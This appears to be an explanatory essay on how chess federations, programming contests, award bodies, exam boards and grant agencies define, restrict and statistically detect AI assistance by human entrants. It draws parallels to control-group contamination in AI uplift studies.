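# How human-only competitions define and detect AI assistance, and what this teaches about measuring AI uplift

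## What a human-only rule has to establish

A human-only rule makes a result ineligible if it was produced with some stated kind or amount of AI assistance. AI assistance is any contribution by an AI system to a result credited to a person, from a grammar correction to the whole work. Chess federations, programming and hacking contests, exam boards, grant agencies and award bodies have adopted versions of this rule, and each has to determine whether a particular result complies. Researchers who measure how much AI helps people at dangerous tasks, such as growing a pathogen or breaking into a network, have a similar problem, because they need a comparison group that worked without AI and most of its members have AI on their phones.

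Chess has long experience with human-only rules. Chess engines, programs that evaluate positions and play far better than any human, overtook people well before language models (AI systems that produce text or code in reply to written requests) could write a passable essay.

In late 2014 Ivan Tetimov, a Bulgarian chess player rated 2158, entered an open tournament in Benidorm, Spain. A rating summarises a player's past results; the best humans are rated a little above 2800 and the best engines above 3000. After nine rounds Tetimov led a field of 167 with seven wins and two draws, against opponents about as strong as he was. During the ninth game the arbiters noticed that he kept his left thumb over his left ear for two hours, moving the pieces and writing down the moves with his right hand. Afterwards the chief arbiter inspected his right ear with a torch and found nothing. Tetimov refused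 to let anyone look in his left ear, and the organisers expelled him.

Nobody found a device, and nobody saw Tetimov receive a move from outside. He said that he understood little Spanish, that the witness he had asked for was missing and that the search offended him. The remaining evidence was his moves. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo whose statistical model the world chess federation FIDE uses, measured how closely about 290 of them agreed with the choices of four engines. He then compared that agreement with what the model predicts for an honest player of Tetimov's strength. It was about 4.5 standard deviations above the prediction, or slightly more, for three of the engines and 3.0 for the fourth. FIDE's ethics commission banned Tetimov for two years. The commission conceded in its written reasons, *Motivation*, that without the statistics it might have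 had to acquit him.

Arbiters sometimes find direct evidence of cheating. In the case described in FIDE's *Alleged Cheating at ‘Ljubljana Chess Festival 2025’* (2026), they found a phone in a boy's shoe with his own game open on it. The commission banned him for two years and held Regan's statistical report irrelevant. But that kind of evidence depends on someone being present to search the player, and nobody searches a student who writes an essay at home. For most work, an examiner has to infer AI assistance.

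It is easy to wrongly infer engine use from a player's moves. In 2006 Veselin Topalov's manager accused Vladimir Kramnik, Topalov's opponent in the world championship, of getting computer help because about 78% of Kramnik's moves matched the first choice of a commercial engine. Most of those moves were forced, as FIDE later pointed out, so a strong player would have found them anyway. FIDE sanctioned both Topalov and the manager for an unsubstantiated accusation. A match rate is evidence of cheating only when compared with how often an honest player would have matched the engine in the same positions.

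### The parts of a rule

A human-only rule needs a definition of prohibited help, a way to limit access to it, evidence of its use, and a threshold for acting on that evidence. FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) are a useful example because they cover all four in one short text.

FIDE defines cheating as the deliberate use of electronic devices, or of other sources of information or advice, during a game, and it counts attempts as cheating. Because players may take no outside help at all, nobody has to decide how much is too much. By contrast, the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* requires that screenplays "must be human-authored", but leaves open what happens to a script with one machine-suggested scene. The Academy reserves the right to ask for more information about how a film used AI. For acting,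 it will consider only roles "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent". According to Euronews' *Oscars new rules announced* (2026), the Academy declined to say whether a forthcoming AI-generated performance by Val Kilmer would qualify.

To limit access, FIDE bars phones, smart glasses and watches from the playing hall, along with less obvious items such as pens and wallets. Refusing a scan is itself an offence. This rule is useful because arbiters can tell whether a player submitted to a search even when they can't tell whether the player had outside help.

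Investigators may weigh physical finds, observed behaviour, statistics and the opinion of grandmasters. Statistics alone create a presumption of cheating, which the player must rebut, at 5.00 standard deviations for games across a board and 4.25 for games online. If there is other evidence, 2.50 is enough to support it. Under these later thresholds, Tetimov's 4.5 would not have been enough alone, but it was well above the 2.50 needed to support the evidence of the thumb and the refused search.

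When evidence for one part is missing, the case depends more on the others. In August 2024 arbiters in the Netherlands found a phone in the sock of a 19-year-old amateur, who refused to unlock it. Nobody had seen him use it. The Dutch federation's court cleared him of cheating because it could not prove that he had used the phone or meant to, while FIDE found him guilty and banned him for three years, with one year suspended. FIDE may have applied a different standard, but it also had more evidence. *FIDE Bans Dutch Teenager After Phone Found Hidden In Sock* (TarjeiJS, 2025) reports that the Dutch court ruled before Regan's analysis was available.

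### Where the work is done, and what is at stake

Chess players compete for prize money, ratings and titles, either in a hall supervised by an arbiter or online from home. In programming contests, people write code under a time limit, and an automatic judge runs it on hidden test data. They compete from home in many rounds and in a supervised room for some finals, and a good rating can help them get a job. Capture-the-flag contests are hacking competitions in which solving a security problem reveals a hidden string, the flag, that earns points. Teams usually work on their own machines with their own tools, and they compete for prizes and a reputation among security professionals.

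Exam boards supervise candidates in halls but also mark coursework done elsewhere, and the grades decide who gets a university place. Grant agencies see only a finished proposal, written over weeks in the applicant's own office, and award research money partly because they believe the ideas are the applicant's. Award bodies such as the Academy judge work that many people made over months or years, and a prize can change what those people are able to do next. In general, the longer the work takes, the less control these bodies have over the conditions in which it is done, and the less chance they have of catching someone while they are breaking the rules.

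### How far to trust a test

Whatever evidence a body relies on, it works as a test that marks some results as suspicious.

Many such tests start from a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations by which a result exceeds what was expected. Regan (2025), in *Arbiters Corner April 2025*, explains it with coins. A fair coin tossed 100 times should give about 50 heads, with a standard deviation of 5, so 65 heads is a z-score of 3 and happens roughly once in 750 tries. Similarly, a chess player rated near 2100 should match the engine Stockfish on about 50 moves in 100. Expected agreement rises only from 39% at a rating of 1400 to 61% at 2800, so a cheat who gains a great deal of strength may change the number of matching moves only a little.

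Sensitivity is the share of AI-assisted cases that a test flags. If 100 players use an engine and the test flags 60 of them, its sensitivity is 60%. Regan conceded to TIME in 2022 that his test is "not so sensitive". He said it should catch a player who takes help three times a game over nine games, but a player who does so once or twice a game could gain an advantage and go undetected. The grandmaster Kirill Shevchenko confessed to using a phone during the 2024 Spanish Team Championship. Yet when FIDE's Fair Play Commission argued for a harsher penalty in FIDE's *Alleged cheating at the Spanish Team Championship* (2025), it accepted that it could not produce statistical evidence against him, because it would have had to pick out one game and ignore the rest. It reasonably insisted that this did not exonerate him.

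The false positive rate is the share of unassisted cases that a test wrongly flags. About one honest performance in 32,000 reaches a z-score of 4 or more by chance. FIDE's prize-giving events produce close to 100,000 performances a year, so a test with a threshold of 4 would flag about three honest ones annually. In 2023, Regan's rough screening tool put a player rated in the 1400s five standard deviations above expectation, but the player had scored only 4 points from 9 games, an unlikely result for someone using an engine.

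The last quantity is the base rate, the share of all cases that are AI-assisted before anyone applies a test. Regan uses a medical example in which a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test for it is 99.9% accurate. Among 10,000 people, the test will flag the one patient and about ten healthy people, so someone who tests positive is still about ten times as likely to be healthy as to have the disease. For a test of AI assistance with sensitivity s, false positive rate f and base rate b, the share of flagged cases that are AI-assisted is sb / (sb + f(1 − b)).

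In chess, the same test score can imply very different odds of cheating in person and online, because the base rates differ so much. The lecture slides *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation* put the rate at between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 10,000 for games in person, and between 1 in 50 and 1 in 200 online. Honest players reach a z-score of 3.54 about once in 5,000 performances. If we assume, generously, that every cheat reaches it too, the odds that a flagged player cheated are even at best in person, but between 25 to 1 and 100 to 1 in favour of cheating online. These base rates are a weak point, since they are estimates by experienced people and nobody can count the cheats whom no test has caught.

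### The same problem in an uplift study

Uplift is the difference in task performance between people with AI access and similar people without it. To measure it, researchers usually assign volunteers randomly to a treatment group, which gets AI, or a control group, which is meant to work without it. If 30 of 50 people in the treatment group complete the task and 20 of 50 in the control group do, the estimated uplift is 20 percentage points.

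Contamination occurs when members of the control group use AI. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies, distinguishes it from spillover, in which the control group benefits from AI indirectly, for instance through a tip from a colleague in the treatment group. Anyone with a browser can use a language model, and one interviewee expected cheating to be a much bigger problem than in a drug trial, where control patients probably cannot get the drug.

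People running a study therefore need the same four things as people running a contest. Even defining the human-only condition takes some thought. Paskov and colleagues found that some studies restrict the control group to basic internet search or non-AI tools, while others let it consult human experts or use other software. Each choice changes the baseline for measuring uplift.

Contests resemble uplift studies only in part, because a contest has to decide whether a particular person cheated, while a study has to estimate an average accurately. Suppose AI raises the chance of success from 40% to 60%. If one person in a control group of 50 secretly uses AI, the group's expected success rate rises from 40% to 40.4%, which no one would notice. In a contest, that person may take first prize. A false accusation can also end a chess career, while a study can exclude a participant's data without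 accusing anyone of cheating.

A test far too weak to judge an individual may still be good enough to estimate how many people in a group used AI. If 200 of 1,000 people secretly used AI, a test with a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 5% would flag 120 of the users and 40 of the others. A quarter of the flagged people would be innocent, so no fair tribunal would convict on the test alone. But a researcher who knows both rates can recover the true share of users by subtracting the false positive rate from the flagged share (16% minus 5%) and dividing by the gap between the two rates (55 points), which gives 20%. The rates must be known for that task and those people. Small samples also make the estimate less precise. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants; with 55 of them in the control group, chance alone would give the 20% estimate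 a standard error of about nine points.

Contests expel people for using AI, but copying that remedy can make a study worse. If researchers drop control participants whose results look too good, they will drop some who did well without AI. This lowers the control average and makes the uplift look larger than it is. Keeping participants who secretly used AI in the control group usually makes the uplift look smaller than it is, at least where AI helps.

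Contest organizers and researchers both need to know how people perform without AI, and this is unusually easy to estimate in chess. Regan could estimate how an honest Tetimov would have played because FIDE rates its players and he could draw on thousands of games by others of similar strength. He treated Tetimov as a 2260 player, about a hundred points above his listed rating, to allow for improvement and for doubt about the rating. A study of novices attempting an unfamiliar laboratory procedure has no ratings or archive of old games. Its estimate of unaided performance comes from the control group, and if some of that group used AI, there may be little else to check the estimate against.

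## How rules define prohibited AI assistance

A chess player can play without outside help, so FIDE can forbid all of it. Programmers rely on code editors and search engines, novelists on word processors, and film studios on specialised software, much of which now contains AI. The bodies that judge their work therefore have to decide which AI assistance matters.

Competitions differ in what their rules require a judge to determine. Some forbid AI for particular purposes, so the judge must determine how the entrant used it. Others forbid almost all use, so the judge mostly needs to determine whether the entrant used it at all. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, limits how much of an application can come from AI, while the Grammy Awards require a minimum human contribution to a recording. At least one contest allows AI freely and only prohibits hiding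 its use.

### What the AI was used for

Codeforces, a website that runs online programming contests, adopted a rule on AI use in September 2024, just after OpenAI released its o1 model. According to The Decoder, o1 reached a rating of 1807 in simulated Codeforces contests. *Rule Restricting the Use of AI* (MikeMirzayanov, 2024), posted by the site's founder, forbade AI for some tasks during a contest and allowed it for others.

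Contestants may have a model translate a problem statement, but not summarise or interpret it. They may use code completion, in which an editor suggests the next few words or lines of code as they type, but "only for syntax and minor coding suggestions". They may not give a model all or part of the problem to get a solution, or ask it to fix code that the site has rejected. The general principle is that AI must not help with understanding, logic or decisions "in a way that substitutes your own reasoning". The text was the same three months later and still seems to be in force.

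This kind of rule suits the purpose of the contest, which is to find out who can work out an algorithm, not who can type it fastest. But people disagree about where reasoning stops and typing begins. In the comments on MikeMirzayanov's post, one contestant asked how having a model write Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, differed from pasting it from a file of prepared code, as many regulars do. Another replied that Dijkstra's algorithm was hardly a sub-problem, which would put it outside the ban. Two more argued about using AI to convert a finished program from Python into C++, which runs faster. One thought the site was meant to test problem solving, not translation speed. The other thought the language was part of the solution, and that anyone who chose Python because it is quick to write should accept that it is slow to run.

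AtCoder, a Japanese site that runs similar contests, at first had nearly the same rule. Under *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC and ARC Due to Technological Advancement* (2024), contestants could use code completion to write faster but not to solve a problem or get ideas. AtCoder dropped this rule within a year because, according to *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC Due to Technological Advancement* (2025), it could not draw a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable suggestions, and an editor might offer a sophisticated suggestion that the contestant never wanted. For example, someone who starts typing a function's name to save a few keystrokes may get the whole algorithm. A ban based on purpose works best when users control what the tool does, and contestants only partly control code completion.

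In June 2025, AtCoder introduced a rule on AI use for its heuristic contests, where people look for the best solution they can find to a problem too hard to solve exactly, and improve it by repeated experiment (AtCoder, 2025). Contestants could ask a model for strategies and have it write and debug the code. They could not automate the experiments, for example with a script that sends the same request 100 times and compares the results. AtCoder worried that automation would make contest results depend on how much computing a contestant could pay for.

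By July 2026 this line had failed too. AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026) explains that some ordinary chat services had begun to write, test and improve code in a loop after a single standard request. A contestant could break the rule without changing how they used the service, and might not be able to tell.

The organisers of RITSEC's 2026 capture-the-flag contest, a university event, forbade using AI "to autonomously solve challenges". They meant to let players read the AI summary above a page of search results, or ask Claude what a common type of attack is, but not give a model a challenge's files or anything derived from them. The word "autonomously" doesn't make that distinction clear. Suppose a player copies one confusing function out of a challenge, asks a model what it does and solves the rest alone. A judge who follows the wording would allow this,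 because the model solved nothing by itself, but a judge who knows what the organisers intended would count it as a violation. The organisers' own explanation would have made a better rule, because a chat log would show whether a player had given a model part of a challenge, while judges could read the same log and still disagree about how autonomous the model was.

### Whether anyone used AI at all

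AtCoder's (2025) rules, adopted in October 2025, instead prohibit generative AI during its algorithm contests, where a program is either right or wrong, and then list what contestants may still do. The only substantial exception is translating the problem statement. Contestants who use a chat model for this must begin with a prompt that AtCoder supplies, which asks only for a translation and forbids summaries, algorithms and strategies. Tools that can only translate don't need the prompt. The rules prohibit all other uses, including code completion, help with error messages and conversion between programming languages. AtCoder previously allowed conversion but banned it after several reports that models had produced something else despite their instructions.

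This rule leaves judges little to interpret. If a contestant hands over a chat log, the judge can compare its opening with the prescribed text. Contestants may still use code that an AI wrote before the contest began, which looks odd beside the ban. They can bring a whole library of AI-written algorithms but can't ask an AI for another one during the contest. The dispute about Dijkstra's algorithm raised the same issue, which AtCoder has settled according to when the AI wrote the code.

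The October rules also restricted AI in the Grand Contests, AtCoder's hardest series. AtCoder had previously left these contests unrestricted because it planned to set only problems that AI could not solve, but an AI solved the third problem in Grand Contest 073. The organiser had tested the problems on one of OpenAI's strongest models until he ran out of queries, and the model had not solved them. He apologised to the contestants.

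AtCoder replaced its permissive rule for short heuristic contests with a near-total ban, effective 29 August 2026. Under AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026), contestants may not consult a chat model about anything from understanding the problem to interpreting their scores. They may use a prescribed prompt to translate the problem statement or to convert the contest's own tools into another programming language. Unlike in the algorithm contests, they may also use code completion, but only the features AtCoder lists by name from GitHub Copilot, Cursor and JetBrains.

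AtCoder bans code completion in algorithm contests but allows it in heuristic contests, for sensible reasons. In an algorithm contest, a contestant could describe the solution in a comment and let the editor write the program, using code completion like a chat model. Heuristic contests require much more code, so typing it all by hand would be a burden, and completion tools respond immediately without working through an approach to the problem. That last reason describes the products available in August 2026, and AtCoder allows them only "at present". A list of product names is easy to check, but it becomes outdated once one of the products improves.

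On 19 December 2025, the science fiction writers' association SFWA replaced a partial ban on language models with a total one. That morning, its *On the Nebula Awards Rules for Our Current Nominations Cycle* (2025) confirmed that works "wholly written" with language models could not win a Nebula Award. Authors who had used a model in any other way would have to disclose it, and voters could decide for themselves. Gizmodo reported that several authors and fans condemned this as a half-measure against AI. Hours later, the association's president announced a stricter rule in *Amended Rules for the Nebula Awards* (Ristau, 2025), and the board apologised three days after that. Works written "either wholly or partially" by language models are now ineligible, and the association will disqualify works whose authors used one "at any point during the writing process".

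The morning's rule would have excluded almost nothing, since a book with even one human-written sentence is not wholly machine-written. The evening's rule is flawed because its two halves cover different conduct. If a novelist asks a model how long a sailing ship took to cross the Atlantic and then writes every sentence herself, the first half leaves her eligible because the model wrote none of her book, but the second half disqualifies her because she used it during the writing process. I doubt many members wanted to exclude her, but a judge who did so would be reading the rule correctly.

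### Which part of the work counts

Even a total ban on AI needs a defined scope. Two disputes in late 2025 were about whether the rule covered only the finished text or game, or also its packaging and the steps taken to make it.

The Indie Game Awards made games "developed using generative AI" ineligible, and this condition was public when nominations opened (ScreenHub, *The Indie Game Awards 2025*, 2025). On 18 December, Sandfall Interactive's role-playing game *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* won Game of the Year and Debut Game. Two days later, the organisers withdrew both awards and gave them to *Blue Prince* and *Sorry We're Closed* (Malay Mail, 2025).

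When the game came out in April, it included a pillar with posters containing AI-generated text and images. The studio replaced such material within five days, according to GamesBeat, and described the image in its patch note as a "placeholder texture". That summer, a founder of the studio told *El País* that it had used some AI, but not much. PC Gamer (2025) noted that the newspaper later amended the article to state that nothing in the game was made with generative AI. The organisers say the studio told them on submission that it had used no generative AI in development, then confirmed on the day of the ceremony that it had.

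The amended article and the disqualification are consistent, because the game may well have contained no AI-generated element by December even though the studio had used AI to develop it. A judge who examined only the current version would have found nothing wrong. If the awards had excluded only games that *contain* AI-generated material, the dispute would have been about whether the version sold during the first five days counts. Instead, the organisers had a clear rule against using AI in development, and eventually an admission. Windows Central saw a risk that such strict rules encourage studios to keep quiet about using AI. That risk is at least as great for the Nebulas, where an author who truthfully discloses AI use is now disqualified.

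The other dispute concerned book covers. The trust that runs the Ockham New Zealand Book Awards judges books as a whole, including the jacket, and for 2026 it excluded works with AI-generated illustrations or AI-authored content. In November 2025 it removed Stephanie Johnson's *Obligate Carnivore* and Elizabeth Smither's *Angel Train* from a fiction prize worth NZ$65,000 because of their covers, though nobody suggested that either author had used AI to write. RNZ's *Top writers ruled out of NZ book awards due to AI covers* reports that a bookseller had suspected the covers were made with AI and that the publisher, Quentin Wilson, confirmed it.

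Wilson objected that the trust released the rule in August, months after designers would have finished the covers. He also told The Spinoff (*How two AI book covers forced the publishing industry to reckon*, 2025) that he had assumed the designers would use AI and had believed the books met the criteria. He thought it acceptable for designers to come up with an original concept and then have AI work on it. Smither said that the angel on her cover had taken many hours to get right. Judges could disagree about whether an image rendered by a machine under hours of human direction is AI-generated or a designer's work made with a new tool. The trust's policy allowed AI for "research, minor editorial, or formatting support", but this exception is about text and gives no guidance on images.

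The New Zealand Book Awards Trust readmitted both books on 5 December, as it announced in *Book Awards Trust relaxes ruling on AI covers for 2026 awards* (2025). It defended the rule but accepted that two fine authors had suffered for their publisher's mistake. Three other publishers had read the rule and told the trust that AI had originated their covers, and the trust invited them to resubmit. It kept the restrictions on AI-written text. I think this was the right result, since the prize is for fiction and the writers had no control over the covers. The case also shows that eligibility can depend heavily on whose use of AI counts, which few of these rules specify.

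### How much of the work came from AI

The NIH limits the use of AI in applications rather than banning it, because a ban would mean telling scientists to give up tools that most of them use. In summer 2025, it announced that from the 25 September deadline onwards it would not consider applications that are "substantially developed by AI" or contain sections that are (NIH, 2025). It doesn't regard such work as the applicants' original ideas. Applicants may still use AI "in limited aspects to reduce administrative burden", according to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025).

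Neither document defines "substantially" with a number or specifies what to measure. Suppose one scientist writes ten pages of rough notes containing her hypothesis and every experiment, and a model turns them into polished prose. A second scientist asks a model for a hypothesis and a plan, then writes the application in his own words. A reviewer who counts AI-written sentences would reject the first application, while one who cares about original ideas would reject the second. Both could defend their decisions under the policy, because its test concerns development and its stated purpose concerns ideas. The NIH also says it will use software to detect AI-generated content, and software that analyzes only the finished prose is much more likely to catch the first scientist than the second.

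The clause about sections raises another doubt because it can be harsh. If a model wrote only the description of the laboratory's equipment, the application would still contain a section that AI substantially developed, and the text provides for rejecting the research plan too.

The same policy contains a second rule that requires no judgement to apply. The NIH will accept no more than six applications a year from any one principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project, with exceptions for training and conference grants. It introduced the cap because AI tools had enabled some investigators to submit more than 40 applications in one round. The cap affects few people, since only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six applications in 2024.

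Counting applications is a poor test of AI assistance. Someone can submit six machine-written proposals and stay within the cap, while a scientist who writes seven without AI exceeds it. But the number of applications was a large part of what troubled the NIH, and an investigator who would have sent 40 can now send only six, regardless of who or what wrote them. When the harm comes from volume, an organization can limit the volume and then face the hard question of authorship in fewer cases.

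### How much of the work came from a person

The Oscars were at first close to neutral on AI. In April 2025, the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences stated in its *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 98th Oscars* (2025) that AI tools "neither help nor harm the chances of achieving a nomination". Voters were to consider how far a human was "at the heart of the creative authorship", which made human authorship one merit among others that each voter could weigh freely. A year later, for the 99th awards, the Academy made human authorship a condition of eligibility for screenplays and acting roles. This moved the decision from thousands of voters, who never have to agree, to officials, who must rule each screenplay or role eligible or ineligible.

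The rules don't restrict most other uses of AI in film. *Most mainstream films already use AI* (Binns and Thomas, 2026) lists software that breaks a script down into a shooting schedule, cleans up sound and makes a first pass at editing, as well as the machine learning that coloured the characters' eyes blue in *Dune: Part Two*. The rules are harder to apply when AI alters something a person did. Tom Hanks and Robin Wright plainly performed their roles in *Here* (2024), but Robert Zemeckis had an AI company make them look decades younger as the camera filmed them. In *The Brutalist*, AI modified voices, and a voter who admires an accent in such a film may partly be admiring the software's work. The requirement that humans "demonstrably" perform a role excludes a wholly synthetic actor, but it doesn't specify how much of a human performance AI may improve.

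In June 2023, Michigan Public's *And the award goes to AI ft. humans* (2023) described the Grammys' test for work made by both humans and AI as new. Under the current version, in the Recording Academy's *GRAMMY Awards Rules & Guidelines* (2026), a recording with AI-generated elements is eligible if the human contribution is "meaningful and more than de minimis". The Recording Academy defines de minimis as "so minor as to merit disregard". The human contribution must also be relevant to the category. A singer who performs a song written by an AI model can compete for a performance award, but the song can't compete for a songwriting award.

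This last condition is the best idea in the rules discussed here, because judges no longer have to reach a single verdict about a work that several people and machines made. The Recording Academy treats samples, which are pieces of older recordings used in new ones, in a similar way. A song with samples can enter the songwriting categories, but the writers of the sampled material can't be nominated for it. Likewise, whoever is responsible for the AI-generated part of a work can't receive a Grammy for that part.

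The AI's share of a work can't be measured, but most of these rules can be compared by the share they would allow if it could. The Nebulas now allow none. The NIH's limit lies somewhere in the middle. The Grammys accept any share that leaves more than a negligible human part, and SFWA's morning rule would have excluded only works written entirely by AI. A song that is 70% AI-written might well win a Grammy, while a grant application with the same share should fail. The Recording Academy requires more than 66% of an album's playing time to be newly recorded, since minutes can be counted, but it sets no percentage for human authorship and reserves that decision to its "sole discretion".

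### Whether the entrant disclosed it

COMAP, an American organisation that runs mathematical modelling contests for student teams, sets no limit on AI use but requires teams to report all of it, including AI built into other software. Teams get a practical problem and submit a report of up to 25 pages. COMAP (2025) allows them to use AI throughout the process but advises caution when using it to choose models, write code and draw conclusions. Teams must cite the tools in the text and append a *Report on Use of AI* with the exact wording of each query and the complete output. The appendix doesn't count towards the page limit.

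COMAP prohibits undisclosed use of AI. Its judges don't need to define authorship, but they must decide whether a disclosure is complete, which may be just as hard to prove. COMAP's sample entries for chat models have a place for every query and answer, but one of its examples for GitHub Copilot just states that the team used auto-completions for the code in its mathematical models. Full disclosure is harder with auto-completion because a code editor may make hundreds of suggestions in an afternoon, and a student would have trouble remembering which ones she accepted.

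### Five uses under five rules

The table applies one rule of each kind to the same five uses of AI. "Probably" means the rule's text doesn't settle the case, so the answer is based on the rule's apparent purpose.

| Use of AI | AtCoder algorithm contests | Codeforces | NIH applications | Grammys, songwriting | COMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Problem statement only; a chat model needs the set prompt | Problem statement only, without summary | Probably allowed for short passages; unclear for a whole application | Allowed; the original lyricist remains the eligible writer | Allowed if disclosed |
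| Grammar correction | Banned, even in a code comment | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed | Allowed if disclosed |
| Code completion | Banned | Allowed for syntax and minor suggestions | Probably allowed | No bearing on music or lyrics | Allowed if disclosed |
| Debugging | Banned | Banned after the site rejects a program; otherwise unclear | Probably allowed | No bearing on music or lyrics | Allowed if disclosed |
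| Idea generation | Banned | Banned | Unclear for one suggestion; probably barred for the central idea | Allowed if the human part of the song is more than de minimis | Allowed if disclosed |

In AtCoder's short heuristic contests, only the entry for code completion would change substantially.

Two careful judges would rarely disagree about the AtCoder and COMAP columns, but they would often disagree about the other three. If an NIH applicant wrote her whole proposal in Portuguese and had a model translate it, one reviewer would see a limited, administrative use of AI, while another would object that the model chose every English word. The Codeforces rule forbids using AI to diagnose errors "based on system feedback" and gives a rejection by the site as its example. If a contestant's program crashed on her own computer before she submitted it, a strict judge would count any error message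 as system feedback, while a lenient one would apply the ban only to the site's verdicts.

The Grammy rulebook doesn't settle whether choosing among AI outputs is a form of writing. A songwriter might generate 200 choruses, reject 199 of them and change two words in the one he keeps. After a week of listening and choosing, which is part of what a producer does, he has written only two words. Whether his authorship of the lyrics is meaningful depends on whether the choosing counts.

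The two clear rules are clear because they ignore how much a use of AI matters. AtCoder treats using AI to correct a comma in a comment the same as copying a solution from it, and COMAP requires teams to report both in the appendix. This is reasonable for a contest that lasts hours or days. It is harder to accept for a grant application that took months, in which some AI assistance is nearly certain and most of it is harmless.

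### AI inside ordinary software

A total ban on AI assistance is hard to state because people can now use AI without knowing it. Previously, they had to open a separate program and ask it something.

AtCoder lets contestants search the internet, but search engines now put AI-written overviews above the results. In October 2025 it announced that contestants generally may not view these overviews, but that one that happens to appear is not automatically a violation. Deliberately using one may lead to a suspended account. Contestants can switch to another search engine, install a browser extension that hides the overviews, or add "-ai" to their Google queries, a method AtCoder calls imperfect. To enforce the rule, a judge would have to know whether a contestant read an overview or scrolled past it. RITSEC's organisers did not face this problem because they did not object to the overviews.

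Software updates can add AI assistance to a code editor without the user asking for it. In March 2026, the Codeforces contestant Victor0902 (2026) wrote in *Autofill* that an update had added Copilot to their editor. It mostly completed lines, but sometimes it produced large pieces of well-known algorithms. The contestant asked whether this was allowed and, if not, how to remove it. Under the Codeforces rule, whether Copilot is allowed depends on what it suggests each time.

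Writers and designers also use everyday tools that may include AI. Wilson, the New Zealand publisher, told RNZ that authors already rely heavily on Photoshop and Grammarly. SFWA tried to address this with its first rule. When it apologised, its board explained that it had wanted to inform voters about "the many forms of LLM that now influence writing processes". The total ban that replaced the rule gives no guidance on a grammar checker whose maker has quietly added a language model.

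Even a careful definition of AI can be too broad or hard to apply. AtCoder defines generative AI by its technology, as AI that can "generate new data such as text or code based on training data". This covers translation tools, so translation needs an exception, and it arguably covers phone keyboards too. Contestants in the algorithm contests may use code completion if it isn't based on AI, so they have to know how their editor's code completion works.

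Rules that ban *using* AI also need to specify whether the ban covers use unrelated to the contest. Some heuristic contests last for days, and many contestants have jobs. AtCoder's *Survey on Participation Divisions for Long-Term AHCs* (2026) proposes a human-only division for these long contests that explicitly permits AI for work, study and private matters unrelated to the contest. Without this exception, a programmer who went to work during the contest would probably break the rule.

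AtCoder thinks that writing large amounts of code without AI will become increasingly uncommon, and it doesn't expect to keep narrowing the list of permitted features each time AI improves. Once AI is cheap enough, it may instead give every contestant the same fixed allowance for an official model and prohibit all others. Judges would then only have to determine whether a contestant had used a different model.

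## Keeping AI out of exams and playing halls

Organisers who control what people can access while they work have less to detect afterwards. AtCoder, for example, cannot see whether a contestant at home read the AI overview above a page of search results. An exam board avoids this problem when its candidates sit in a room without a search engine.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 contestants would use AI if they could, and the organisers have a test that flags 60% of AI users and 1% of honest contestants. The test alone would catch 60 users, miss 40 and wrongly flag 9 honest contestants. If the organisers instead searched everyone at the door and stopped 95 of the 100, only 5 would use AI, and nobody would face an accusation based on statistics. Running the same test after the search would flag 3 of those 5 and about 10 honest contestants, so most of the people flagged would be innocent. Organisers with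 good access control therefore need a stricter statistical threshold, which is why FIDE sets a higher one for over-the-board games than for online games.

### In the exam room

The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), whose members are the eight largest providers of qualifications in the UK, sets common rules for school exams. JCQ (2026) tells candidates not to bring notes, phones, tablets, earphones, smart glasses or watches into the room. The ban covers even analogue watches, which can't run a language model, but a total ban means invigilators (exam supervisors) don't have to tell a smartwatch from an ordinary one across a hall. Candidates still need to know the time, so JCQ's *Instructions for Conducting Examinations (ICE)* require a clock that they can see from their seats.

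Schools must also display a poster outside each exam room, on which JCQ (2026) warns candidates that they could lose the whole qualification for possessing a banned item. An invigilator who finds a phone doesn't have to show that the candidate used it. The Dutch chess federation's court, however, wanted proof of use or intent in the case of the phone in the sock.

During the exam, candidates who talk to each other risk disqualification. Anyone who needs the toilet must wait for an invigilator to escort them, according to JCQ's *Preparing to sit your exams* (2026). Pupils with more than five and a half hours of GCSEs (the exams most pupils take at 16) on one day may sit them all that day, with supervised breaks between papers. Otherwise, an adult supervises them overnight to keep them from learning about a paper that others have already taken.

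### In the playing hall

Chess organisers search people more thoroughly than schools do. A few seconds with a phone can give a chess player one good move, which can be enough to win the game, but won't do much for a candidate writing essays for three hours. According to Wenner's *Ken Regan ’81* (2016), FIDE introduced metal detectors and security cameras at tournaments through guidelines it adopted in 2014.

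FIDE's *Fair Play Protection Measures* (2024) calls for the most protection at world championships and tournaments with more than €100,000 in prizes, followed by national championships and tournaments with at least €15,000. An ordinary rated tournament needs only one device from a list that includes hand-held metal detectors, Bluetooth scanners and thermal cameras. FIDE initially made these measures mandatory only for its own world events and others that it funds, so most tournament players have probably never walked through a scanner.

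At the 2025 World Cup in Goa, officials began searching the hall for hidden devices nearly two hours before play. They then screened the players with a walk-through frame, thermal equipment and two kinds of electronic scanner, according to *FIDE World Cup 2025* (Nair, 2025). One kind detects devices that are transmitting. The other, a non-linear scanner, detects semiconductors, so it can find a phone that is switched off. During the games, officials counted how often each player went to the toilet or fetched water. The chief fair play officer, MS Gopakumar, said that the cheats he had caught at earlier events in India first drew his attention by their posture at the board, as Tetimov did in Benidorm.

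A scan is useful only if the player doesn't pick up a device afterwards. The Serbian Chess Federation's *Fair Play Measures World Amateur 2025* (2025) required players at the 2025 World Amateur Championship to be scanned again if they left the hall between their scan and the start of the round. For the 2026 world championship match in Geneva, FIDE (2026) requires that the chief arbiter be able to see into the players' rest lounge. A player may leave the venue during a game only with permission and with an arbiter beside him. Breaking these rules can cost him up to $10,000.

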